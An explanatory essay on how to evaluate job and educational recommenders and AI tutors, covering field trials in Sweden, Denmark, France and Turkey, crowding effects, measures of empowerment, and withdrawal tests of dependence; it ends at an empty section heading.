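Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, carries almost all the country's vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built a collaborative-filtering recommender for it, which they describe in *How can AI improve search and matching?*. The software learned from the vacancies people had clicked in the previous 30 days. It left out about 15% of vacancies, the most popular ones, to avoid sending everyone to the same few employers. Between April 2021 and March 2022, the site showed suggestions to a random half of 1.9 million users. Only a random half of the 605,000 vacancies could appear as suggestions.

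The software also drew up a list of vacancies for people in the control group, but the site didn't display it. The researchers could therefore count how often people clicked on those vacancies without any suggestion.

| Measure | Effect of showing suggestions |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended vacancies | +44% |
| Clicks on all vacancies | +0.4% |
| Applications for recommended vacancies | +31% |
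| Applications for all vacancies | No detectable change |
| Employment within six months | +0.6% |

The first two rows are consistent because the recommended vacancies attracted only about 3% of the control group's clicks. A 44% increase in those clicks adds roughly 1.3% to the total, and people clicked about 1% less on everything else, so the suggestions mostly changed which vacancies people looked at rather than how many.

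The employment figure comes from a later version of the paper, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*. In the 2023 version, it was 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points over the 60.5% of the control group who had some earnings in the months after the software first drew up a list for them. The researchers could check employment only for people who had registered with the employment service, about 245,000 of the 1.9 million. Average monthly earnings did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

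Four people in a thousand is a small effect, but showing suggestions to one more user costs almost nothing. Among a million registered job seekers, an effect of that size would mean about 4,000 more people in work, provided they didn't take jobs that others would have got.

Evaluators also need to distinguish getting a job from getting the recommended job. In the 2023 version, recommending a vacancy made a person 10% more likely to work for that employer, while the later version puts the increase at 5%. Both are relative increases on a baseline chance of about 4 in 10,000. Working for the recommended employer benefits a person only if the job is better than what they would have had otherwise. The researchers found no significant effect on wages in the jobs people got, and could rule out a difference of more than about 5% in either direction.

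### Why extra applications achieved less

Applications are better evidence than clicks, but Le Barbanchon and colleagues found that they also exaggerate the benefit. Across all the vacancies on people's lists, including the half that the site withheld, applications rose by about 9%, but employment in those jobs rose by only about 2%.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 applications normally lead to 60 jobs, a success rate of 6%, which is close to the Swedish figure. The suggestions bring in 90 more applications, but only 2% of these succeed, so they lead to about two more jobs. Applications have risen by 9% and jobs by 3%. We should expect this pattern if people had already applied for the vacancies that suited them best.

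People also dropped some applications when they followed the suggestions. If the dropped applications had been no better than the added ones, employment in these vacancies would have risen by 3.1%. But the dropped ones would have been more likely to succeed, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point.

When the software recommended the same vacancy to many people, the suggestions had larger effects on clicks and applications but no larger effect on employment. The employment gains came mainly from less popular vacancies. They were larger for people who had left school early and for people who were out of work when the suggestions began.

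### Crowding

Most vacancies have room for one person, so a recommender can help one job seeker at the expense of another. An ordinary A/B test may count this as a gain. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in each group would find work without a recommender. If the suggestions help ten people in the treated group get jobs that would have gone to ten people in the control group, the test shows 610 people in work against 590. This looks like a gain of 20, although the total number of people in work is still 1,200.

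To detect crowding, researchers can vary how many people in an area receive the advice. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues did this in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022) with everyone on unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people, who had to visit the employment service's website every week. One group saw a panel on the site showing the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, another saw suggestions for different occupations, and a third saw both.

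In regions where fewer than half of job seekers had the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. In regions where more than three-quarters had it, recipients did no better than the control group. The control group in those regions was not harmed and may have gained. Recipients were competing with one another, because similar people received similar advice and applied for jobs in the same occupations. A pilot that gave the advice to a tenth of job seekers would therefore have overstated the benefit of a national launch.

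Crowding seems to have been much weaker in Sweden. Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that it reduced the 2% gain by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also kept some local job markets out of the experiment for its last five months. Vacancies that the site never recommended received about as many clicks and applications in markets with recommendations as in markets without them. They think personal lists of vacancies cause less crowding than advice about whole occupations, which is plausible.

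However, only half of Platsbanken's users saw suggestions in the Swedish experiment, and the Danish gains disappeared only where more than three-quarters of people received the advice. That experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if everyone on Platsbanken saw suggestions. Firms with more of their vacancies among the suggestions didn't hire detectably more people, although the comparison may have been too weak to reveal a small increase.

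Standard accuracy measures don't account for crowding. nDCG scores each person's list separately, so a hundred lists with the same vacancy at the top can all get perfect scores, though at most one person can get the job. *JoLA job landscape aware job recommendation* (2025) proposes a recommender that spreads its suggestions more evenly, so that fewer vacancies go unseen while others have too many applicants. Its experiments on public datasets show trade-offs between this aim and the usual recommendation measures.

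### Two French trials

The French employment service runs a website called La Bonne Boîte, which predicts which firms are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, used it in an experiment with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. They emailed about 500,000 of the job seekers links to particular firms. They chose the firms to maximize the total number of jobs found, allowing for each firm's expected hiring, the difficulty of changing occupation, and how many others they were sending to the same firm.

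The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term contracts by 1%, which is a modest success. Someone who gets two six-week contracts has found work twice but may have spent most of the year unemployed, so it would help to count months in work as well as new contracts.

In a survey, about 7% of people reported applying to the firms the researchers had recommended, but the recommendation emails caused only about one percentage point of this. About one in 143 of the applications the emails caused would lead to a job. If these rates hold for each recommendation, 14,300 recommendations would be followed by about 1,000 applications. The emails would have caused 143 of those applications, leading to one extra job.

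The choice of firm still mattered. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the website. Applications in a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in a neighbouring one, so a recommender should encourage people to look more widely only where the other occupation has clearly better prospects. Applications also seemed less likely to succeed as a firm received more of them, but the estimate was imprecise because the emails changed the number of applications very little.

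The other trial tested more general advice. Bob Emploi, a website from a French non-profit, suggested sectors and places to look in, gave tips on topics such as interviews, and sent reminders and encouraging messages. It didn't list vacancies. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues encouraged some of 212,277 job seekers to use it (*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*).

People took up some of the tips. In a column on the website of AMSE (2022), an economics school in Marseille, the researchers report that those who received the encouragement were slightly more likely to use their personal and professional contacts, and to get back in touch with firms after applying. They were also somewhat more likely to feel supported in their search. But they didn't spend more time searching, send more applications or report higher well-being. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia,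 Crépon and colleagues (2026) found no improvement in employment over 18 months, overall or in any subgroup.

The website would have counted as a success if the evaluation had measured only whether people followed the tips or felt supported. The comparison includes people who ignored the encouragement to use the site, so it could understate the effect on compliers, who used the site only because they were encouraged to. But the sample was large enough to give precise estimates. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that such websites may need to combine coaching with specific job recommendations. The Swedish results are consistent with this, although specific recommendations had only small effects there too.

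### What a vacancy is worth

A recommender that learns from applications favours jobs people want, while one that learns from past hires favours jobs people can get. Both matter, and *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one score. In their model, a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time and applies if a job offers enough to justify the effort of applying and the risk of rejection, so a job she is less likely to get has to offer more.

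Let a be the chance that this particular person applies when she sees the vacancy, and p the chance that she gets the job if she applies. Then

worth = p × a × (average gain from the job, given that she applied).

An application shows that she expected to gain something, but not how much. The model infers the size of the gain from how likely she was to apply, since people seldom pass up a job that offers them a great deal. Let Δ be how far the job's usual appeal to people like her exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. Her own taste adds a random amount to Δ, and she applies if the total is above zero. If these random amounts follow a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve, then, in suitable units,

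a = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ), so 1 − a = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

a × average gain = ln(1 + e^Δ) = −ln(1 − a)

worth = p × −ln(1 − a).

Here are three invented vacancies for one job seeker.

| Vacancy | Chance that she applies (a) | Chance of the job if she applies (p) | Chance that she applies and gets it (a × p) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 |
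| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

A recommender that ranks jobs by how likely she is to apply would put A first. But B is worth about 40% more to her than A, because her application would be three times as likely to succeed, even though she is only half as likely to apply. Ranking by the chance of success alone would put C first, though that job hardly interests her.

The formula describes one person's interest in a vacancy and ignores crowding from other applicants. If the site recommended B so widely that p fell from 0.06 to 0.04, B would be worth only 0.0042 and A would be the better suggestion. The formula also assumes that she knows her chances. If she overrates them, she will apply for jobs she is unlikely to get, and the formula will overestimate what those jobs offer her. A persuasive assistant could cause a similar error by talking her into applying, which would raise a without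 making the job any better.

### Testing the formula on real job seekers

Bied and colleagues ran two field tests with the French employment service, each time emailing people a link to ten recommended vacancies. The list was opened by 18,947 of the 102,314 people invited in March 2022 and by 30,973 of the 150,000 invited in June 2023.

The first test compared two existing recommenders and some mixtures of them. One looked for vacancies that matched the preferences people gave when they registered, such as occupation, distance and pay. The other predicted hires from past data. Their rankings were almost completely different. On average, the vacancy that best matched a person's stated preferences came 4,403rd in the other recommender's ranking.

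People gave the lowest ratings to the lists that best matched their stated wishes, and clicked on them least. They gave the highest ratings to lists that kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring prospects and ranked those by stated wishes. These lists also had the highest click rate, about 15% above that of the stated-wishes lists. This is mild evidence that people care about their chances of being hired as well as the job. The employment service's formula may also have summarized what people wanted poorly, since it gave occupation and skills a weight of about a third each and pay less than 7%.

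For the second test, the researchers added two recommenders. One predicted applications, and the other, called Vadore.2, predicted hires from both predicted applications and stated wishes. Each led to about twice as many applications as the stated-wishes list. People applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so hires were too rare to compare most of the recommenders directly. Instead, the researchers estimated a and p for each vacancy and compared the average worth of the lists.

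Vadore.2 came close to the best list the formula could produce, and the recommender that predicted applications was only a little behind. Bied and colleagues call the gap between ranking by applications and the optimal ranking positive but "quantitatively modest", so applications are a reasonable proxy on that website. One likely reason, which their estimates support, is that people already considered their chances when they applied. The researchers warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations influence more strongly whether people apply.

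Application rates this low also simplify the formula. At a = 0.01, −ln(1 − a) is 0.01005, so a vacancy's worth is almost exactly a × p, the chance that the person applies and gets the job. An employment service could use a × p as the score and lose very little.

However, the model determines which list counts as best, so coming close to that list doesn't prove that people were better off. Neither test had a group that received no recommendations, so the tests show which lists people preferred and which vacancies they applied for, but not whether any of the lists helped more people find work than no list would have.

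### More sessions, less mastery

Learning is easier to measure inside the product, because an app can set a quiz. Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025) say in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* that few developers of educational recommenders use such results to evaluate their systems. The researchers tried it with NamazApp, which teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. Prayer isn't a work skill, but the method would suit many kinds of training.

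The researchers listed what learners should be able to do, such as washing correctly before prayer, and linked each learning outcome to the quizzes that test it. They then randomly divided 5,751 learners into three groups for two weeks. One group followed a fixed sequence that the app's team had designed. The other two received suggestions, one from collaborative filtering and the other from a method that used the links between items and learning outcomes.

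| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Click rate on recommendations | Average mastery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.39 |
| Fixed expert sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.46 |
| Links to learning outcomes | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.42 |

Learners using collaborative filtering came back most often but had the lowest mastery scores. Those following the fixed sequence had about 9% fewer sessions and scored 19% higher on mastery. Click rates showed no difference between the methods, and an operator choosing by number of sessions would have picked the one with the worst learning result. A fixed order may work well here because later steps depend on earlier ones, whereas collaborative filtering suggests whatever similar learners used.

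Askarbekuly and colleagues did not establish that the differences in mastery were statistically significant, so the ranking of the three methods could be partly luck. Their scoring of mastery is another reason for caution. They added up each learner's best result on any relevant quiz for each learning outcome, counting the outcome as zero if the learner hadn't tried one.

The score therefore depends on how many quizzes people take as well as how much they know. Suppose one learner tries two outcomes and gets 90% on each, for a total of 1.8. Another tries four and gets 50% on each, for a total of 2.0. The second learner has the higher score but may not have learned any of the four properly. The fixed sequence may have done well partly because it led people to take more quizzes, or a wider range of them. Taking the best result also rewards people who repeat a quiz until they get it right.

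The researchers chose not to give separate tests before and after, because they wanted to show that an app could measure learning during normal use. Their method takes little enough effort to run all the time. But giving all three groups the same test at the end, including people who had stopped using the app, and repeating it a month later would be a better way to find out which sequence teaches best. If the app doesn't mark or prompt the answers, the test would also indicate what people can do without it.

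### Four kinds of result for teachers

A test on the website can show that the maths teacher understands a technique, but not that she uses it or that it helps her class. Guskey's levels of evidence separate four results, leaving aside the school's support. The figures below are invented, for 100 teachers who finish the module on short quizzes.

| Result | How to measure it | What the site finds | What a poor result would suggest |
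|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating straight afterwards | 80 teachers liked it | The module is dull, or the site offered it to the wrong people |
| Learning | Each teacher writes a quiz for her own class | 65 write a good one | The explanation is unclear |
| Changed practice | An observer visits lessons next term | 15 use quizzes regularly | Teachers lack time or materials, or the school gets in the way |
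| Pupils' results | The same test in comparison classes | No detectable gain | Too few classes use quizzes, or quizzes don't help |

The module does well on the first two measures. Most of the loss comes between knowing how to write a quiz and using one in class. A clearer video wouldn't fix that, but ready-made quizzes might. If the site's operators measured only satisfaction and pupils' results, they would know that something had gone wrong but not what to change, and they might drop a useful technique that hardly anyone had tried.

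Lesson observations are expensive. The site could measure changes in practice more cheaply by analysing recordings of the teacher's lessons and telling her how often she asks pupils to explain their reasoning. This feedback may help her, but once she knows that the software counts these questions, she may ask more of them without waiting for the answers. Her score would then rise even though her teaching hadn't improved. To check whether the feedback improves teaching, the site could give it to a random half of teachers, record everyone's lessons, and ask observers who don't know which teachers had feedback to judge how well they use pupils' answers. A separate test for the pupils would then show whether the change in practice had helped them learn.

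Even a clear gain for pupils doesn't prove that the recommender chose well, because the module may be good for everyone. The next table gives invented figures for the points each module adds to a class's average test score.

| Class's main problem | Quiz module | Fractions module |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils forget earlier work | 4 | 1 |
| Pupils confuse fractions and ratios | 1 | 4 |

If half the classes have each problem, giving every teacher the quiz module adds 2.5 points on average. A recommender that always finds the right module adds 4, so personal recommendations add another 1.5 points. But if the quiz module added 4 points in both kinds of class, the site could recommend it to everyone and do just as well. An evaluation therefore needs to compare the recommender with a sensible fixed choice, as the NamazApp researchers did, not just with no training.

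Such an experiment has to randomise teachers, because all the pupils in a class share the same one. This reduces how much can be learned from a given number of pupils. If each class has m pupils, and a share r of the variation in their scores comes from differences between classes, then

effective number of pupils = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Suppose 100 teachers take part, each with 25 pupils, and r is 0.15. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the 2,500 pupils provide only as much information as about 540 unrelated ones. With 100 teachers, the site could probably detect a large change in how they teach but could easily miss a small gain in what their pupils learn.

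## What would it mean for a recommender to empower its user?

Suppose a job site sends a woman ten good vacancies every week. She applies for some of them and eventually gets a job she likes. But the site does all the searching, so she never learns where employers advertise, which job titles to look for or what the work usually pays. Employment records would show a success. Whether the site has empowered her depends on the definition of empowerment, and researchers have at least four.

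### What she is able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1980s to judge how well people's lives are going. It distinguishes functionings, which are things a person does or is, such as being well fed or having a job, from capabilities, which are the functionings she could really achieve if she chose to. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the standard example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. Their functionings are alike because neither is eating, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

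A recommender's log records what people chose but not the options they had or lacked. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* criticizes Netflix and Spotify on these grounds. They cater for "casual viewing" and "lean-back listening" partly because their engagement data suggest that users prefer them. Under the capability approach, Netflix would ask whether a viewer who wanted a demanding film could easily find one.

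Whether a resource gives someone a capability also depends on conversion factors, which can be personal (such as reading skills), social (such as gender roles) or environmental (such as climate). A bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. Likewise, if four of the ten vacancies are at a business park with no bus service and the job seeker has no car, she has only six real options.

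*From Engagement to Empowerment*, a position paper by Vittoria Vineis and Gabriele Tolomei, formally maps the components of a recommender to the constructs of the capability approach. The mapping is meant to answer critics who have called the approach too abstract for engineers to use. Vineis and Tolomei use it to identify "structural and recursive gaps" that limit people's real opportunities. They conclude that evaluators need to look beyond engagement and that users should take part in redesigning these systems. The table shows an invented mapping of this kind for the job site.

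| Part of the job site | Construct | In the job seeker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and ranking | Resources | The ten vacancies she receives |
| Usually none | Conversion factors | No car, a forklift licence, nerves at interviews |
| Usually none | Capabilities | The jobs she could find, get and travel to |
| Log of clicks and applications | Functionings | The vacancies she applied for |

In this example, the structural gap is that the site has no data for the two middle rows. A recursive gap appears if the site learns from her applications. She applies for warehouse jobs because the site sends her warehouse jobs, and the next list contains more of them.

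To measure her capabilities, an evaluator could take a random sample of local vacancies, including ones the site never showed her, and work out how many she could find, get and travel to. Comparing her with similar people who don't have the site would show what the site adds. The evaluator must also decide which capabilities matter. Ratti and Graves point out that being able to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities, but these are broad, so a job site would have to work out which ones its vacancies affect.

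By this definition, the site expands what the job seeker can do while it keeps sending her vacancies, but it does not add to the abilities she has developed herself, which Nussbaum calls internal capabilities.

### Autonomy and competence as needs

Self-determination theory in psychology holds that people thrive when they satisfy three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes evaluating recommenders with questionnaires from self-determination research, because AI ethics guidelines often call for respect for autonomy without saying how to measure it. One example is the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which measures how far people act in line with their own values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how well they resist pressure from others.

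The index measures a personal trait, but Varshney suggests averaging it over many users to evaluate a system, as researchers have done with new technologies for older adults. An operator would need to randomly assign users to different versions of the system and compare their averages, and a trait may still change too slowly for a test of a few weeks to detect.

The job seeker would probably answer the questionnaire favourably. Nobody forces her to apply for anything, the jobs suit her, and a few interviews may make her feel competent. But she has not become any better at finding vacancies. If the site had taught her to search, she might feel less competent for the first month, because she would make mistakes that the site now prevents. How capable people feel matters in itself, since feeling powerless is unpleasant. But researchers who want evidence of ability would need to test people's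 skill as well as give them a questionnaire.

### Learning what she wants

Psychologists call the fulfilment of a person's potential self-actualisation. *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson, 2016) proposes that recommenders should help people develop, explore and understand their own preferences. Most recommenders take preferences as given and look for items that match them. If the job seeker has only ever worked in warehouses, neither she nor such a recommender is likely to discover that she would enjoy working in a laboratory.

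A follow-up, *Beyond the top-N* (2018), describes algorithms for four extra lists to show beside the usual best matches. According to *Interactive Visualizations of Transparent User Models for Self-Actualization* (2022), such lists can include items the recommender may have wrongly predicted the user will dislike, items it can't make a prediction about, and items that are new or controversial. The job site could add five vacancies for which its predictions are uncertain. Her reactions would give the site information about her tastes, and she might learn something from them too.

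The evidence so far concerns what people intend and how they describe their experience. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues found that giving readers different self-actualisation goals influenced which news they intended to read. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025), people used conversations with a music recommender based on a language model to reflect on and organise their tastes.

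A stricter test would check whether people get better at predicting what they will like. Researchers could compare people's forecasts with their later ratings, as in the MovieLens study. If forecasts improved more among people who had the extra lists than among those who had only the best matches, people would have learned something about their own tastes from the lists. The job seeker could be tested on how well she predicts her enjoyment of a day's trial in each of several jobs.

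*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, predicts that recommenders will both help and hinder authenticity. Clicks and other behavioural signals reveal little about second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. The job seeker may keep opening well-paid sales vacancies while wishing she cared less about money, a conflict similar to the one between the impulsive and reflective selves in the potato chip model. But seeing a list full of sales jobs might also make her ask whether that is really who she is.

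Ten good matches a week do little for her by this definition, unless some of them are for work she has never considered.

### Counting possible futures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of control that would apply to a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a person with money in the bank. They treat an agent's actions as signals that pass through the world and back to the agent's own senses. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

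empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later perceptions).

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the perceptions reveal about the actions. If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes),

as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction to the measure, also called *Empowerment*. Two outcomes make 1 bit, four make 2 and eight make 3. Differences that the agent can't perceive don't count.

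Suppose the job seeker sends at most one application a week. With a list of ten vacancies, she can produce any of 11 outcomes, because she can apply to one of the ten or to none. The table compares her with someone who gets the same list but can also find six other vacancies on her own.

| | With the site | Without the site |
|---|---|---|
| Can't search | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
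| Can find six more vacancies | 17 outcomes, 4.09 bits | 7 outcomes, 2.81 bits |

While the site is running, the two women differ by only about 0.6 bits. If it closes, one has no options left and the other keeps about two-thirds of her bits.

These figures count applications as outcomes. Suppose instead that only a job offer counts, and each application has a 6% chance of leading to one, close to the Swedish figure. One application a week, chosen from ten vacancies, is then worth 0.06 × log₂10 = 0.20 bits. A list of twenty vacancies would raise this to 0.26, but doubling her chance of success would raise it to 0.40. By this measure, a site that taught her to write much better applications could help her more than one that sent a longer list.

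Knowledge can also add bits without adding options. Suppose one of two agencies handles nursing jobs and the other handles office jobs, and they swap at random every week. If she doesn't know which is which, she can't control the kind of job she is offered by choosing an agency, so she has 0 bits. Knowing which is which gives her 1 bit, because she can then choose between nursing and office jobs.

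### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | What to measure | Result for the job seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Jobs she could really find, get and do | More than before, while the site works |
| Psychological needs | Her answers about autonomy and competence | Probably higher, with no gain in skill |
| Self-actualisation | How well she can predict which work will suit her | Little change |
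| Distinguishable futures | Outcomes she can bring about, in bits | 3.46 with the site, 0 without it |

How people feel may often correlate with their empowerment as measured in bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was high.

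Measuring empowerment in bits conflicts most sharply with measuring it by capabilities, because bits count every outcome equally, even those nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three moves. One assistant offers her seven switches that do nothing she cares about. She can flip one or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant lets her reach any one of four goals at the first, second or third move. Including the case where she reaches none, that makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise bits would give her the switches. In the same way, choosing at most one of 500 vacancies that a job seeker would never accept gives almost 9 bits, compared with 3.46 for ten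 good ones.

The alternative measure in that paper starts from a list of goals a person might have, estimates how likely she would be to attain each one if she pursued it, and combines the results. This is closer to Sen's idea and doesn't count useless switches, but somebody has to choose the goals. The two measures also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was something the person might want. Rankings by bits and by attainable goals agreed on only about 79% of pairs of situations.

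An operator could partly measure empowerment from its logs if it also asked people what they were looking for. Suppose job seekers want one of eight kinds of work and everyone ends up in one of them. If 60% get the kind they wanted, compared with 12.5% by chance, what people want clearly affects what they get. The paper uses these two figures to calculate a minimum for the information that outcomes carry about goals, which is 0.91 bits here. But this minimum also rises when people get what they want less often than by chance, so an operator should report the two percentages as well.

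The number of bits can also fall when a user comes to understand herself better. Suppose the job seeker realises that she only wants to work in a laboratory, and permanently removes everything else from her list. Three vacancies a week remain, so she drops from 3.46 bits to 2, although she probably prefers the new list.

For her, however, the choice of definition matters less than whether the evaluator measures her with or without the site. She scores well on both capabilities and bits while the site is running, but poorly on both if it closes.

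### When reliance is harmless

The site hasn't necessarily failed the job seeker. People sensibly rely on many things they couldn't replace, such as maps of land they don't know how to survey. Most people look for work only a few times in their lives, and she may have better uses for the time it would take to learn to search. Whittlestone and colleagues, whom Varshney quotes, accept that automation can improve lives by saving time on mundane tasks, but warn that it may also cause widespread deskilling.

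Reliance on a tool is harmless if three conditions hold:

- The tool stays available.
- Its user can notice its errors.
- She doesn't need the lost skill for anything else.

A printed map usually meets all three conditions. It lasts for years, a missing bridge is obvious when you get there, and few drivers need surveying skills for anything else. The maths teacher's site fails the third condition because she also has to choose techniques mid-lesson, when she realises from a pupil's question that half the class is lost and has no time to consult a website.

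The job site could fail all three. It might close, start charging or begin to favour employers who pay. The job seeker can tell when a vacancy on her list is bad, but not when a better one is missing. Searching also teaches people what jobs pay, which helps them negotiate a salary even for a vacancy someone else found.

These conditions can fail without the user noticing, and the second often fails because the third has. To spot an error, people often need the skill they have stopped using or never learned. Suppose the site quietly drops employers who don't pay it, and the average salary on the job seeker's list falls from $33,000 to $30,000 while salaries elsewhere stay the same. Someone who also searched on her own would probably notice. The job seeker sees ten plausible vacancies, as she always has, and takes one. She loses $3,000 a year, but she is satisfied, and her answers about autonomy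 and competence don't change.

Reliance can still be the better choice when a condition might fail. Suppose she would need 60 hours to learn to search well, and would spend an extra 300 hours searching if she lost the site without having learned. If only these hours matter, she should rely on the site as long as the chance of losing it when she needs it is below 60/300, or 20%. But she has little basis for estimating that chance, and even less for estimating how often the site leaves out a better vacancy. An outside evaluator could check for omissions by regularly comparing the lists people receive with a random sample of all vacancies in their area.

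## How can one test whether people are left more capable or more dependent?

Someone who uses a recommender for a year may learn from its suggestions, or may stop learning because she no longer has to think about the problem. Her clicks, satisfaction and results can look the same in both cases while she still has the recommender. To tell which happened, researchers can take the recommender away and compare her with similar people who never had it.

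### The withdrawal test

The test has four steps:

1. Randomly choose half of a group to have the tool, while the other half works as usual.
2. Measure how well both halves do the task during this period.
3. Remove the tool and give everyone the same new test of the same skill.
4. Test everyone again weeks or months later, still without the tool.

Suppose the teachers' site does this with its recommendations. In the test, teachers read descriptions of several classes and choose a technique for each one, and scores run from 0 to 100.

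| | Teachers who had the site | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the site is available | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| Just after its removal | 55 | 65 | −10 |

The site raises scores by 15 points while people use it and lowers them by 10 points once they no longer have it. An evaluation that stopped after the first row would show only the gain.

The teachers' scores fall by 25 points without the site, from 80 to 55, but this overstates their dependence. Fifteen of those points are the help they no longer have, and almost anyone who loses a useful tool does worse without it. We can identify the other 10 only by comparing the teachers with the control group, which scored 65. If the teachers had scored 70 without the site, their scores would still have dropped by 10 points, but they would have been more capable than the control group.

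The site could still be worth having. If a teacher makes a share u of her decisions without it, its average effect is 15 × (1 − u) − 10 × u points, which is positive when u is below 60%. However, this average treats all decisions as equally important, and the ones she makes alone during a lesson may matter most.

The delayed test helps show whether an immediate loss lasts. Some of the loss may be disruption, for example if people keep waiting for suggestions that no longer come. If both groups score 63 a month later, the teachers have recovered with practice. If they are still 10 points behind, the harm is more lasting. Gains can also fade, so a good immediate result needs a delayed test too.

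### Why testing the same people before and after is not enough

An evaluator could save money by dropping the control group and testing the same teachers before they get the site and after they lose it, but could then mistake other causes of a change in scores for the site's effect. Suppose new teachers who use the site go from 40 to 55. If similar teachers without it went from 40 to 65 in the same year, because they were learning from experience, the site held its users back by 10 points. Similarly, a fall from 70 to 65 is not evidence of lost skill if the second test was harder and the control group's scores fell just as much.

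Comparing one person's work with and without the tool has a similar weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

When researchers can't randomise people, they can sometimes compare tasks. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics learning platform, to compare word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high schools and 9.0% in middle schools, with no detectable change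 among the youngest pupils, in Grade 5. Less time doesn't have to mean less learning, but Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also examined placement tests and conclude that students built up less knowledge. Comparing the two kinds of problem is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general decline in effort should have affected both. Something other than AI could still have changed how students approach word problems.

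### School mathematics with two chatbots

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a withdrawal test with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had practised.

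The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from teachers, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The table converts the estimates to a scale of 0 to 100.

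| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

An evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have recommended both chatbots. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The 95% interval for that loss is roughly 1 to 10 points, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is not. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group in the exam.

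The harm could have come from the chatbot's mistakes or from pupils copying answers without thinking. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" Where it made more errors, practice scores were much lower, which suggests that pupils copied what it wrote. But its errors made less difference in the exam. The estimates imply a loss of about 3.5 points even on exam problems where the chatbot always got the matching practice problem right, compared with about 5.5 overall. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were using the chatbot as a crutch. That is probably the main reason for the harm, although the 3.5-point loss could be due to chance and the chatbot's mistakes may have contributed.

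Pupils practised and took the exam in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference lasted. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, points out that the experiment involved only one school, when chatbots were new. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such problems, which would remove one source of harm but might make copying more tempting.

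### Programmers learning a new library

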